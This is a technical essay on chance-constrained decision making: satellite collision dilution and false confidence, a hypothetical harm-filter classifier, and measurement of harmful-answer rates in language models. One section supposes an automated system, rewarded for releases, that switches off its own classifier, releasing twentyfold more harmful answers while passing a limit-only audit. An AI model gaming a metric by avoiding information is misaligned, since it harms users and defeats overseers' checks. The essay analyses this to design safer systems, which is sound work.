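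Hogan, Morris and Thompson criticized chance constraints more broadly in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared them with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a bad outcome later at a known cost. For example, an oil company that runs short might buy from a competitor, and a recourse model includes the price. They distinguished mathematical equivalence between the two kinds of model from economic equivalence, and argued that much of practical use is lost in moving from one to the other. They examined published applications, found little evidence that people used chance constraints with the necessary care, and judged the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

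That distinction matters for the filter because the classifier has positive value under a price of 20 and negative value under a limit of 5%, even though both lead to the same decision for every answer. The criticism is strongest where the price is known, as it may be for heating oil. It is weaker for the filter, whose designer may have chosen a probability limit because nobody could agree on a price for harm.

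Charnes and Cooper's *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) argued that their critics had wrongly analysed a simple artificial example and then used it to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson's *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) said that this point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

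Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers a planner who knows the form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and who can observe a sample before deciding. It derives the expected value of sample information for recourse models and obtains similar results for chance-constrained models, using a utility function under which information does not have negative value. LaValle had compared chance-constrained problems under different assumptions about information in *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986). His 1987 note, *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming”*, argued that Jagannathan's utility problem was not equivalent to the original chance-constrained problem, so the result did not refute Blau.

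Jagannathan's *Response*, published alongside it, gave a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on, that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments. Nau then reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, also in 1987, and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

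LaValle's general point holds for the filter regardless of who is right about linearity. A designer can find a penalty that reproduces every decision made under the limit. Information is valuable under that penalty, even though it reduces the number of answers released under the limit. The calculation Blau objected to is therefore possible, but it is a poor way to decide whether to install a classifier, because it leaves out the harm the constraint was meant to control.

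### Gaining by not looking

The omission becomes dangerous when whoever is scored on performance also decides what information to collect. Suppose an automated system chooses which checks the answer filter runs and is rewarded for the number of answers released. At r = 5%, switching off the classifier adds 680 releases per 10,000 candidates and raises harmful releases from 10 to 200. The system still meets the constraint, given the information it still has. An auditor who checked only whether each decision met the limit would find nothing wrong.

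Pozzi and colleagues analyze a human manager who must repair a structure if its probability of failure exceeds a limit set by society. The limit is stricter than the manager's own costs would justify, because the manager doesn't bear the full cost of a collapse. When the probability is below the limit, an inspection can raise it above the limit and force a repair that the manager would rather not make. In their example, the manager would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid being told the result, and up to 35% in the limiting case where the inspection reveals almost nothing. They also cite an environmental clean-up in which people took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a model that predicted success. The law can add to the incentive to avoid information, because it usually punishes knowingly exposing others to a risk more heavily than carelessly failing to notice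 it.

One remedy, which Pozzi and colleagues propose, is to penalize the decision maker for failures and subsidize repairs, with the amounts set so that its loss becomes concave and the limit is no longer needed. Another is to require the inspection. For the filter, that means fixing the set of checks in advance and not letting the system that earns the reward choose them. Lowering the threshold helps only while the prior stays above it. With a threshold of r = 1%, the classifier is very valuable if 2% of candidates are harmful. But if the share drops to 0.5%, a filter without the classifier is allowed to release everything, while one with the classifier has to withhold the 5.5% of answers that it flags.

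*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent about to ship a parcel to an address it stored sixty days earlier. A gate lets the agent proceed only if the expected loss and the posterior probability of harm are both within limits. Otherwise the agent declines, at a fixed cost. Before deciding, the gate runs checks when they could improve the final decision by more than they cost. The same stored address may therefore be good enough for printed documents but need confirmation for a valuable item. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, the gate's checks cost 33.9% less than those of a fixed policy with the same inputs, and neither policy let a harmful action through.

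Even so, the formula for the value of a check can give a free check a negative value. Suppose the address is wrong with a probability of 2%, a wrong shipment costs 2, declining costs 1, the limit on expected loss is 1 and the limit on the probability of harm is 5%. Shipping without a check costs 0.04 on average. The only available check is free and has the same error rates as the filter's classifier. In 6.8% of cases it raises the probability of a wrong address to 27.9%, which is above the 5% limit, so the agent has to decline. The average cost rises to 0.07, so the gate skips the check and ships. If a wrong shipment costs 20, the check lowers the average cost from 0.4 to 0.088 and the gate runs it. As with the manager, the cause is a limit that is stricter than the stated costs justify. A designer could detect this problem by testing whether the gate ever skips a free check.

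### When a controller has reason to look

In other systems, a chance constraint gives the machine a reason to seek information. For example, when the robot's distance to an obstacle is normally distributed, reducing its uncertainty about that distance shrinks the safety margin and lets it drive farther on average.

Bonzanini, Mesbah and Di Cairano (2023), in *Perception-Aware Model Predictive Control for Constrained Control in Unknown Environments*, build a controller that exploits this. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The controller knows the position and motion of its own vehicle but has only an estimate of the surroundings, with a mean and a covariance. Each safety requirement is linear in the state of the vehicle, x, and the state of the surroundings, s. The controller replaces its chance constraint with an ordinary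 one of the form

aᵀx + bᵀμ + γ(Σ) ≤ d,

where a, b and d are known, μ is the estimated mean of s, and γ(Σ) is a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty Σ.

The method differs from others in that Σ depends on the vehicle's own actions. A camera sees less from behind a parked lorry, and some radars can concentrate on one part of the road. The controller predicts how each plan would change Σ, and therefore how large the margin would be at each later step. It may choose a path with a better view because the smaller margin permits a better route afterwards. The objective it minimizes can also include a term for uncertainty, which keeps Σ from growing until no acceptable plan is left.

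Suppose the corridor robot can take a detour to a better viewpoint, which halves the standard deviation of its sensor's error from 1 m to 0.5 m. The posterior standard deviation then falls from 0.894 m to 0.485 m, and the safety margin shrinks from 2.08 m to 1.13 m. The average drive rises from 7.92 m to 8.87 m, so the detour is worthwhile if the robot loses less than 0.95 m of progress by taking it.

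Bonzanini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a controller that has an acceptable plan now will still have one at the next step. One condition is that the predicted margin is never smaller than the margin the estimator later produces. The controller can't know its future measurements when it plans, so it adds some uncertainty to its predictions to meet this condition.

They also assume that the vehicle's actions mainly affect how precise the estimate is and barely change its mean. This is reasonable for an obstacle whose position is roughly normal, because good and bad surprises balance out on average across drives. The same assumption wouldn't work for the answer filter. A planner that made it would predict a 2% probability of harm both before and after running the classifier, and would miss the flagged answers, which account for the entire loss of releases.

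## Can a noisier estimate make an action look safer?

In the corridor, a noisier sensor leads to a wider safety margin and a shorter drive. But in satellite collision warning, once tracking data are poor enough, making them poorer lowers the computed probability of a collision, even when the two objects are on course to hit each other. Engineers call this probability dilution. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain how it arises and argue that it is one case of a fault in every method that turns noisy data into probabilities about a fixed fact.

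### How noise lowers the computed probability

Two objects in orbit usually pass each other so fast that only their offset in the plane at right angles to their relative motion matters. The true offset is the unknown state, and the objects collide if its length is at most R, the sum of their radii. Tracking data give an estimated offset of length D, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation S along each of the plane's two axes. To get the collision probability, the standard calculation centres a normal distribution on the estimate and takes the probability inside a circle of radius R around zero offset.

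The simplest case is an estimated head-on course, where D = 0. When two independent errors each have standard deviation S, their combined length exceeds x with probability exp(−x²/(2S²)). The computed probability of a collision is therefore

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)),

which is close to R²/(2S²) when S is much larger than R. It is about 0.5% at S = 10R and 0.005% at S = 100R. No other estimate gives a higher figure, because moving the centre of the distribution away from the circle only takes probability out of it.

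Suppose R is 10 m.

| Tracking error S | Computed probability, estimated miss of 50 m | Computed probability, estimated direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.21% | 17.7% |
| 35 m | 1.47% | 4.0% |
| 100 m | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| 200 m | 0.121% | 0.125% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% | 0.002% |

For an estimated miss of 50 m, some noise raises the probability because the distribution spreads far enough to reach the circle. More noise then lowers the probability because the distribution spreads so thin that less of it falls inside the circle. At S = 200 m, an estimated miss and an estimated direct hit give almost the same probability, so it depends almost entirely on the noise rather than the estimate.

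Balch and colleagues report that a NASA group treated encounters as high risk above a computed probability of 0.044%. Once S exceeds about 34R, the computed probability is below that level even for an estimated direct hit, so no encounter can trigger an alert. For R = 5 m, this happens when S reaches about 170 m, and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres. Because of dilution, better data can also make a harmless encounter look more dangerous for a while. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the asteroid 2024 YR4. In such cases, the computed probability of an impact rises as observations accumulate, then usually falls.

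### How many collisions the alert misses

Write p_max for R²/(2S²), roughly the highest probability that the calculation can return. When S is several times R, the computed probability for any estimate is about

p_max × exp(−D²/(2S²)).

Now suppose the objects really are on a head-on course. The exponential is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because D exceeds x with probability exp(−x²/(2S²)). No alert follows if the product is below the threshold r, so as long as r is below p_max,

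Pr(no alert | head-on course) ≈ r / p_max.

At the NASA group's level, the alert misses 8.8% of head-on collisions when S = 10R, 35% when S = 20R, and all of them when S exceeds about 34R. Balch and colleagues obtained the same figures by simulation.

Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 estimates for a head-on course with R = 10 m and S = 100 m. With an alert threshold of one in 10,000, the computed probability fell below the threshold in 2% of them. An operator could easily take the threshold to be the share of collisions the alert misses, but 2% is 200 times that share. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman applied a similar formula, from Sweetser and colleagues, to the 2021 to 2024 tracking records of three NASA missions. With the same threshold one day ahead, the alert would on average catch 71% of direct hits on the Terra satellite, 70%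 on NOAA 20 and 39% on the Fermi space telescope.

### The false confidence theorem

Poor data about two satellites' paths give little reason to believe they will collide. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so a 0.5% probability of a collision means a 99.5% probability of no collision, and not knowing the paths well leads to high confidence that the satellites are safe.

Balch and colleagues prove a general version, the false confidence theorem. It covers any method that uses data to spread probability over a continuous unknown quantity without giving any single value a positive probability. Whatever the true value is, and for any confidence level and any frequency below 100%, there is a false claim about the quantity to which the method will give at least that confidence at least that often.

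The robot example illustrates the proof. After a reading, the robot's posterior for the obstacle's position has a standard deviation of 0.894 m, so any 2 mm stretch of corridor has a probability of at most 0.09%. That includes the stretch around the obstacle's true position. After every reading, the robot therefore assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the false claim that the obstacle is outside that stretch.

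Nobody would base a decision on that claim, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that a given system is in danger. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the original theorem shows only that such claims exist. He finds that false confidence affects, roughly, claims that the truth lies outside some convex set. "No collision" is such a claim, because the collision circle is convex. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) also argues that false confidence is not confined to extreme or trivial claims.

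Dilution depends on the unsafe states forming a bounded region. They do not in the corridor, where every obstacle nearer than u is unsafe. If the robot had no prior, growing noise would push the computed collision probability of a given drive towards 50%, not towards zero. Dilution can occur for a robot crossing an open room, as it does for the satellites, because only a limited patch of obstacle positions blocks its path.

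Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between randomness in the world and lack of knowledge. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and the operator fires a faulty thruster that pushes one of them in a random direction. A stronger push makes the satellites more likely to miss each other, so more variance makes them safer. Recomputing their paths from worse tracking data doesn't move either satellite, so it doesn't make them safer. They conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about whether to give probabilities to fixed but unknown facts.

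### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the complaint concerns a fixed true state, while an operator faces many encounters with different true states. If the prior matches how often each state occurs, then 0.5% of the encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.5% end in a collision, however noisy the data. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) explains that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over repeated cases if the prior is correct but can mislead if it is not. When the correct prior is unknown, the paper recommends adjusting the method until it is reliable for every fixed state.

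Some critics of Bayesian methods accept part of this reply. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023) grants that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model, but *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) denies that a poor choice of prior is to blame. The two positions are compatible because the theorem holds the true state fixed, as if no other state ever occurred. Any prior that assigns positive probability to other states is wrong in that setting.

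If one in a million encounters is a collision course and the data carry no information, a computed collision probability of one in a million is correct for each encounter. An operator who ignores every encounter easily meets an overall constraint of one in 10,000 but misses every collision, so the per-state guarantee fails completely. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but we have no evidence that they are far apart.

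The reply depends on a correct prior, and the standard satellite calculation doesn't have one. *Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) showed, as Morris and colleagues explain, that the calculation amounts to Bayes' rule with every offset in an infinite plane equally likely beforehand. Under that prior, a collision has essentially no chance. Carpenter and colleagues restricted the prior to the area that operators screen, which changed the results very little. They also estimated a prior from past encounters, but the average miss distance came out so small, about 5.3 km, that they suspected numerical trouble. Morris and colleagues tried the same method on data from the Hubble telescope, and the fit was so poor that they suspected they had made a mistake. Most past encounters were wide misses, which provide little information about how often very small offsets occur.

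It isn't clear whether the flat prior overstates or understates risk in practice. Morris and colleagues expected it to understate the long-run risk. They combined the computed probabilities over several years and compared the totals with estimates from a model of orbital debris. The two roughly agreed for NOAA 20, but for another satellite, ICESat-2, the computed probabilities implied a much higher risk than the debris model did.

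### Acting when uncertainty regions overlap

Balch and colleagues propose a rule that needs no prior. The operator draws a region around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with probability at least 1 − α, and manoeuvres if the regions overlap or come within R of each other. The rule can miss a collision only if at least one region fails to contain its object, so by the union bound it misses at most a fraction 2α of collisions. With regions that extend four standard deviations, the limit is about 0.23%. More noise enlarges the regions, so the operator manoeuvres more often.

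Elkantassi and Davison instead test the hypothesis that a collision is coming. In a simplified version that Morris and colleagues describe, the operator computes how often a head-on course would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the actual one. With equal errors in both directions, this p-value is exp(−D²/(2S²)). If operators dismiss an encounter only when the p-value is below α, they will miss a share α of head-on collisions, whatever the noise. In this simple case, an alert level of α × p_max on the computed probability would have the same effect. Operators can therefore still use the standard calculation, but they need to set a threshold for each encounter, with lower thresholds for noisier encounters.

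These rules require many more manoeuvres than the usual threshold. In 2019, Hejduk and colleagues applied the overlap rule to past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft in which dilution occurred. Two days before the encounters, the overlap rule with 95% regions would have required 364 manoeuvres, compared with 48 under the usual threshold. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, found an even larger difference for regions of three standard deviations. At altitudes of 600 to 800 km, the rule would require about 78 manoeuvres per spacecraft per year, compared with about one under the usual threshold. At 350 to 500 km, it would require about 247, compared with about 8.

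Hejduk and Snow defend the practice of presuming a miss unless good data indicate a collision. They note that more than 90% of the debris objects that could destroy a satellite are too small to track, and that operators accept this risk whenever they launch. This unavoidable risk limits how much extra manoeuvres can improve safety, but it doesn't justify accepting a risk that an operator could avoid. The better argument for the practice is that every manoeuvre burns fuel, interrupts the mission and can itself go wrong.

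The p-value test requires extra manoeuvres partly because it is set to give far more protection than operators have now. Morris and colleagues report that a p-value threshold of one in 10,000, which would catch 99.99% of direct hits, needs about eight times as many manoeuvres. They add that a threshold of 10% or higher would still catch at least as large a share of hits as current practice does. Carpenter and colleagues compared the p-value with the computed probability on 19,317 real encounters, each altered to produce one hit and one miss. When hits and misses were hard to tell apart, the p-value caught more hits for the same rate of false alarms. The test was artificial, and they want a large trial on historical data before operators switch. Even so, opinion has shifted. Hejduk recommended treating diluted probabilities like any others in 2019, but later co-wrote the Carpenter paper, which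 concludes that the computed probability lacks the properties decision-makers have been led to expect.

### The defence of confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the standard calculation but defend using a confidence distribution instead. They build it directly for the miss distance, from how often each possible true distance would produce an estimate at least as large as the observed one. With an estimated distance of 5, a tracking error of 2.5 and a combined radius of 2, it gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard calculation gives about 5%. They also simulated satellites that were only just on a collision course. As the noise increased, the standard calculation gave a miss a higher and higher probability, while the confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only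 5% of cases.

Martin, Balch and Ferson replied in 2021 that their theorem applies to this distribution too. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, disagree because the distribution can place a lump of probability on a distance of exactly zero, and the theorem assumes there are no lumps. They see the lump as an advantage because it prevents dilution. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) maintains that getting reliable answers about every possible claim requires giving up ordinary probabilities. Belief in a collision and belief in a miss could then both be low when the data are poor.

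The confidence distribution works for a collision alert, which needs a reliable answer to only one question. But the 22% is not the share of such encounters that end in a collision. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the same misreading of p-values, which are often between 10% and 50% several days before an encounter. A designer therefore can't substitute such a figure for the posterior in a per-estimate constraint, or multiply it by the loss from a collision to decide whether a manoeuvre is worthwhile.

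### A classifier that carries no information

Suppose the answer filter's classifier flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm then stays at the prior of 2% for every answer, flagged or not. The filter therefore decides as it would without a classifier and, at r = 5%, releases every answer. The next table shows the results at r = 5% as the classifier's two error rates rise together.

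| Both error rates | Probability of harm if flagged | Withheld per 10,000 | Harmful answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.9% | 680 | 10 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 1,160 | 20 |
| 20% | 7.5% | 2,120 | 40 |
| 30% | 4.5% | 0 | 200 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0 | 200 |

As the classifier gets worse, the filter at first withholds more. When the error rates pass about 28%, the probability of harm for a flagged answer drops below 5%, so the filter withholds nothing. Every probability in the table is correct, and the filter meets its constraint in every row. Blau's result that better information can lower performance under a chance constraint is the same effect in reverse.

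Under a per-state guarantee, a poor classifier makes the filter less useful instead of less safe. If the filter may release at most 1% of harmful answers and the labels carry no information, it can release only 1% of all answers.

### What a designer can check

Before relying on an estimator, a designer can calculate the highest risk estimate it can produce and compare that with the threshold r. For the filter, this is the posterior for a flagged answer. If it is below r, the constraint can't block any release, whatever the classifier outputs. The designer should repeat the check whenever the prior or the error rates change. A separate check is also worthwhile for inputs the classifier handles badly, such as answers in an unfamiliar language, because error rates can vary between types of input just as S varies between satellite encounters.

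A system can pass this check and still miss unsafe cases. At S = 10R, the highest reportable collision probability is more than ten times the NASA group's alert level, yet the alert misses 8.8% of head-on collisions. The designer should also run the whole system on cases known to be unsafe and count how many it stops, which doesn't require a prior.

Some operators also check how the result would change with less noise. Satcat, a collision-warning service, marks diluted encounters and shows the highest probability that a smaller uncertainty could give for the same estimated miss distance. In the 2019 trial by Hejduk and colleagues, acting on this maximum about doubled the number of manoeuvres. The maximum helps less when the noise is very large. For R = 10 m and a threshold of one in 10,000, it exceeds the threshold only if the estimated miss distance is below about 600 m. With a tracking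 error of 1 km, a true head-on course produces such an estimate only 17% of the time. The mark is more useful as a prompt to collect more data, which Balch and colleagues recommend when time allows. For the filter, that would mean sending the answer to a second, independent check.

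## What is the violation probability a share of?

A threshold of 1% means little until the designer specifies what it is a percentage of. After a sensor reading, the robot's violation probability is a share of the places where the obstacle might be, weighted by how likely each one is. For the answer filter, it is a share of the answers that get the same label. Someone who tests a language model might instead use repeated answers to one prompt, prompts in a test set, or answers that users actually receive. The same formula applies to all of these, but a system that meets the threshold for one can still exceed it for another.

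Repeated answers matter because a language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Suppose we test two models on the same 1,000 prompts. Model A gives harmful answers half the time on 10 of the prompts and never on the other 990. Model B gives harmful answers 0.8% of the time on every prompt.

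| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all answers | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Prompts with a harm probability above 1% | 10 | 0 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries | 10 | almost all 1,000 |

At r = 1%, both models pass if the limit applies to all answers together. If it applies to each prompt separately, model A fails on 10 prompts and model B passes. But far more prompts lead to a harmful answer at least once with model B than with model A.

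The test also gives every prompt the same weight, but users send some prompts more often than others. If 4% of users' prompts are like the 10 dangerous ones, 2% of model A's answers are harmful, which breaks the limit. Model B stays at 0.8% for any mix of these prompts. The earlier averaging argument about estimates also applies to prompts, so a limit that holds for each prompt holds for any mix of them.

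### One answer per prompt, or thousands

Real models show the same gap between counts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and used a judge model to score the answers. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one. Qwen2.5 7B also scored 1.6% on single answers but 63.9% on repeated ones, so the two models look equally safe on the first count but not on the second.

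Chance constraints do not usually limit figures like the 74%. A request that gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the 74%, yet it hardly affects the share of answers that are harmful. The 74% matters for someone who can ask the same question thousands of times and needs only one useful reply, but the average harm probability matters more for people who ask once.

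Measuring a harm probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by making an unsafe version of the model, which they get by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample k answers y₁ to yₖ from the unsafe version and compute

(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe model. The ratio p/q corrects for the unsafe model producing harmful answers more often than the original. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for similar accuracy, but it requires access to the model's weights.

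They also used this tool to test how much the wording matters, by having another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more persuasive. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated harm probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A limit that a designer has verified for one prompt may therefore fail for a paraphrase.

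Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied more common changes. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using four temperatures (a setting that controls how random token choice is) and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict on 18% to 28% of the prompts changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. Some of this instability comes from the judging, since the two judge models agreed on only 89.1% of the answers they both labelled.

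Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is right if the designer wants a verdict on each prompt. If the limit applies to the average over the whole test set, one random answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate, because errors in both directions cancel out on average. The test must run at the temperature used in deployment. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed altered the verdict for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

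### A share of safety examples

The fine-tuning method of Entesari and Fazlyab counts examples from a fixed collection of 5,000 prompts with safe answers, not answers or prompts that lead to harm. At r = 5%, at most 250 of these safe answers may lose more than 0.1 in log probability compared with the model before fine-tuning. A loss of 0.1 makes the model about 10% less likely to produce exactly that answer.

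Entesari and Fazlyab replace this count with a ramp, which is much stricter than the stated limit because, at their main settings, it caps the average positive drop at 0.005. If every example had a drop of 0.006, the model would fail the ramp constraint even though no example would be near the 0.1 drop that counts as a violation.

To keep the model within the constraint during training, they correct the direction of each step. Write θ for the model's weights, J(θ) for its error on the new task, and g(θ) for the average of the ramp minus r, so that the constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −∇J. The method allows a direction v only if

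∇gᵀv ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which g changes. If g is zero, the step must not increase it. If g is negative, it may rise at a limited rate, and if g is positive, it has to fall. Among the allowed directions, the method picks the one closest to −∇J:

v = −∇J − λ∇g, with λ = max( (κg − ∇gᵀ∇J) / ‖∇g‖², 0 ).

When ordinary training already respects the condition, λ is zero and nothing changes. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. A single plain gradient step may therefore use up all the remaining slack, and it must, to a first approximation, remove any existing violation.

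The weights are guaranteed to stay within the constraint only if the values of g and its gradient are exact. The program estimates both from 10 examples at a time, so sampling noise can push the model over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer. They also say that common ramps emphasize the examples near or above the acceptable drop. But at their main settings, the ramp has the same slope for every example with a positive drop, so an example that got slightly worse gets as much weight as one that got much worse.

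In the test, each model responded to 700 harmful prompts that it had not trained on, and a moderation classifier judged the answers. The next table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer when the new task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews and half of the training data was harmful.

| Model | Original | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
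|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 79% | 91% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43% | 55% | 67% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43% | 35% | 55% | 34% |

The constrained method kept harm at its level before fine-tuning, as Entesari and Fazlyab intended. It also raised Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 27%, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. But harm was already very high before fine-tuning, because the safety training had made Llama's answers to harmful prompts worse. A model can therefore meet a 5% limit on the share of safety examples that deteriorate and still give harmful answers to 78% of harmful prompts.

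The threshold r made little difference. As it varied from 1% to 20% on Qwen 3.5 4B, between 30% and 32% of the prompts got harmful answers, with no clear trend. The paper doesn't report what share of the safety examples lost more than 0.1, so the results don't show whether any of the models met the constraint.

A further experiment suggests that the two shares can diverge. Entesari and Fazlyab started from a version of Llama that a defence called Antibody had made safer. This model gave harmful answers to 43% of the prompts before they fine-tuned it for sentiment under their constraint, and to 64% afterwards. They think the log probability of the collected safe answers captures only part of the safety that Antibody added, and that the acceptable drop may have been too large for this starting model. Either way, a designer who cares about harmful answers has to measure them directly.

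### A share of the answers to one prompt

Mohandas limits how often a model gives false or otherwise invalid answers to one fixed prompt. The unknown state here is the answer the model will draw next. For the filter, the answer already exists and only its harmfulness is uncertain.

The algorithm draws answers to the prompt one at a time, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or invalid. After each answer, it updates a lower and an upper bound on the invalid share. The bounds form a confidence sequence, so they remain valid whenever the algorithm stops. If the upper bound falls to r or below, the prompt is feasible and the system returns the next answer the model draws. If the lower bound rises above r, the prompt is infeasible and the system returns nothing. If neither happens within a maximum number of draws, the prompt is undecided and the system returns nothing.

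Mohandas tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with r = 40%, a confidence level of 95% and at most 40 draws.

| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with well-known answers | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard, such as questions about future events | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

None of the returned answers was invalid according to the checker. One common method accepts an answer when the model is confident, and another accepts it when the model's repeated answers agree. Both accepted answers to nearly all questions, including hard ones that the model mostly got wrong.

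However, the published formula for the bounds can't produce these averages. At n draws, the distance from the observed share to each bound is

√( ln( 2 log₂(2n) / 0.05 ) / (2n) ).

With no invalid answers, this bound first drops below 0.4 at the 17th draw, so no prompt can count as feasible before then. Even if every answer is invalid, the algorithm needs 7 draws to declare a prompt infeasible. The experiments must have used different bounds or settings, which makes them weak evidence for the guarantee. The formula would also require about 32,000 valid answers in a row to approve a single prompt at r = 1%, the kind of threshold that safety work usually needs.

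The system also returns an answer it has not checked, which is odd because it already has answers that passed the checker by the time it approves a prompt. If the checker is reliable, returning one of those is safer than drawing another. For an infeasible prompt with a 50% invalid share, the system could return one of the valid answers instead of nothing. Certifying the prompt makes more sense if many users will send exactly the same one, because the system can then skip the later checks. The limit applies only to errors the checker can detect if the checker is unreliable.

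### Whether calibrated confidence is enough

Mohandas argues that accepting only confident answers doesn't enforce a chance constraint, even when the confidence scores are calibrated. In Mohandas's example, a model gives invalid answers 10% of the time and assigns the same confidence to every answer. Mohandas says any rule based on confidence then accepts every answer, so 10% of the accepted answers are invalid.

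If scores are calibrated, accepting only answers that score at least 1 − r keeps the invalid share among accepted answers within r, over the population on which the scores are calibrated. But this rule could reject every answer. In this example, calibrated scores would all be 90%, and a designer who wants at most 1% invalid answers would set the cutoff at 99%, so no answer would pass.

The argument is stronger for a single prompt, because inputs with the same calibrated score can still differ in risk. If a model is 99% confident in its answers to 100 questions and always gets the same one wrong, it meets a 1% limit over all 100, but anyone who asks that question gets a wrong answer. Mohandas's algorithm would label this prompt infeasible after a few draws if the checker detects the error.

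### A share of the answers that get through

Mohandas writes the constraint as a limit on the violation probability among accepted answers:

Pr( violation | accepted ) ≤ r.

In the algorithm, this is the same as limiting the invalid share of all answers to a prompt, because the system accepts or rejects the prompt as a whole. The two limits differ for the answer filter, because it rejects some answers and releases others.

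If the filter releases all 9,320 unflagged answers, 10 of them harmful, and a share f of the 680 flagged ones, 190 of them harmful, the limit among released answers at r = 1% is

10 + 190f ≤ 0.01 × (9,320 + 680f),

which gives f ≈ 45%. The filter may thus release about 86 harmful answers that its own classifier flagged. This is almost as permissive as the overall constraint, which allowed 47%, because the filter releases nearly every answer and the two denominators are therefore nearly equal.

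The two limits differ more when the filter withholds more answers. If 18% of the 10,000 candidates are harmful and the filter releases only unflagged answers, users receive 7,880 answers, of which 90 are harmful. Those 90 are 0.9% of all candidates, which meets the overall constraint, but 1.14% of the answers users receive, which exceeds the limit among released answers. Users have more reason to care about the second figure, since withholding an answer does not make the released ones safer.

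Both limits can also let more harmful answers through when users ask more harmless questions. In the example where 200 of 10,000 candidates are harmful, another 10,000 harmless questions would lower the harmful share to 1%. At r = 1%, the filter may then release everything, including all 200 harmful answers. A per-estimate constraint, like the one in Kim and colleagues' text experiment, prevents this particular increase because the probability of harm for a flagged answer is still about 16%. A limit on the share of harmful answers that get through is also unaffected by the added questions.

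### What a lower bound for one prompt can show

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also studies the harm probability for one prompt, but does not rely only on random samples. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Every continuation of a harmful partial answer also counts as harmful, so the partial answer's whole probability counts toward the harm probability.

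The program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it is a lower bound on the harm probability. Unlike a bound from random samples, it needs no confidence level. To find harmful branches quickly, the program prioritizes those whose internal activations resemble the activations of known harmful answers. If this similarity predicts harm poorly, the bound will be smaller but still correct.

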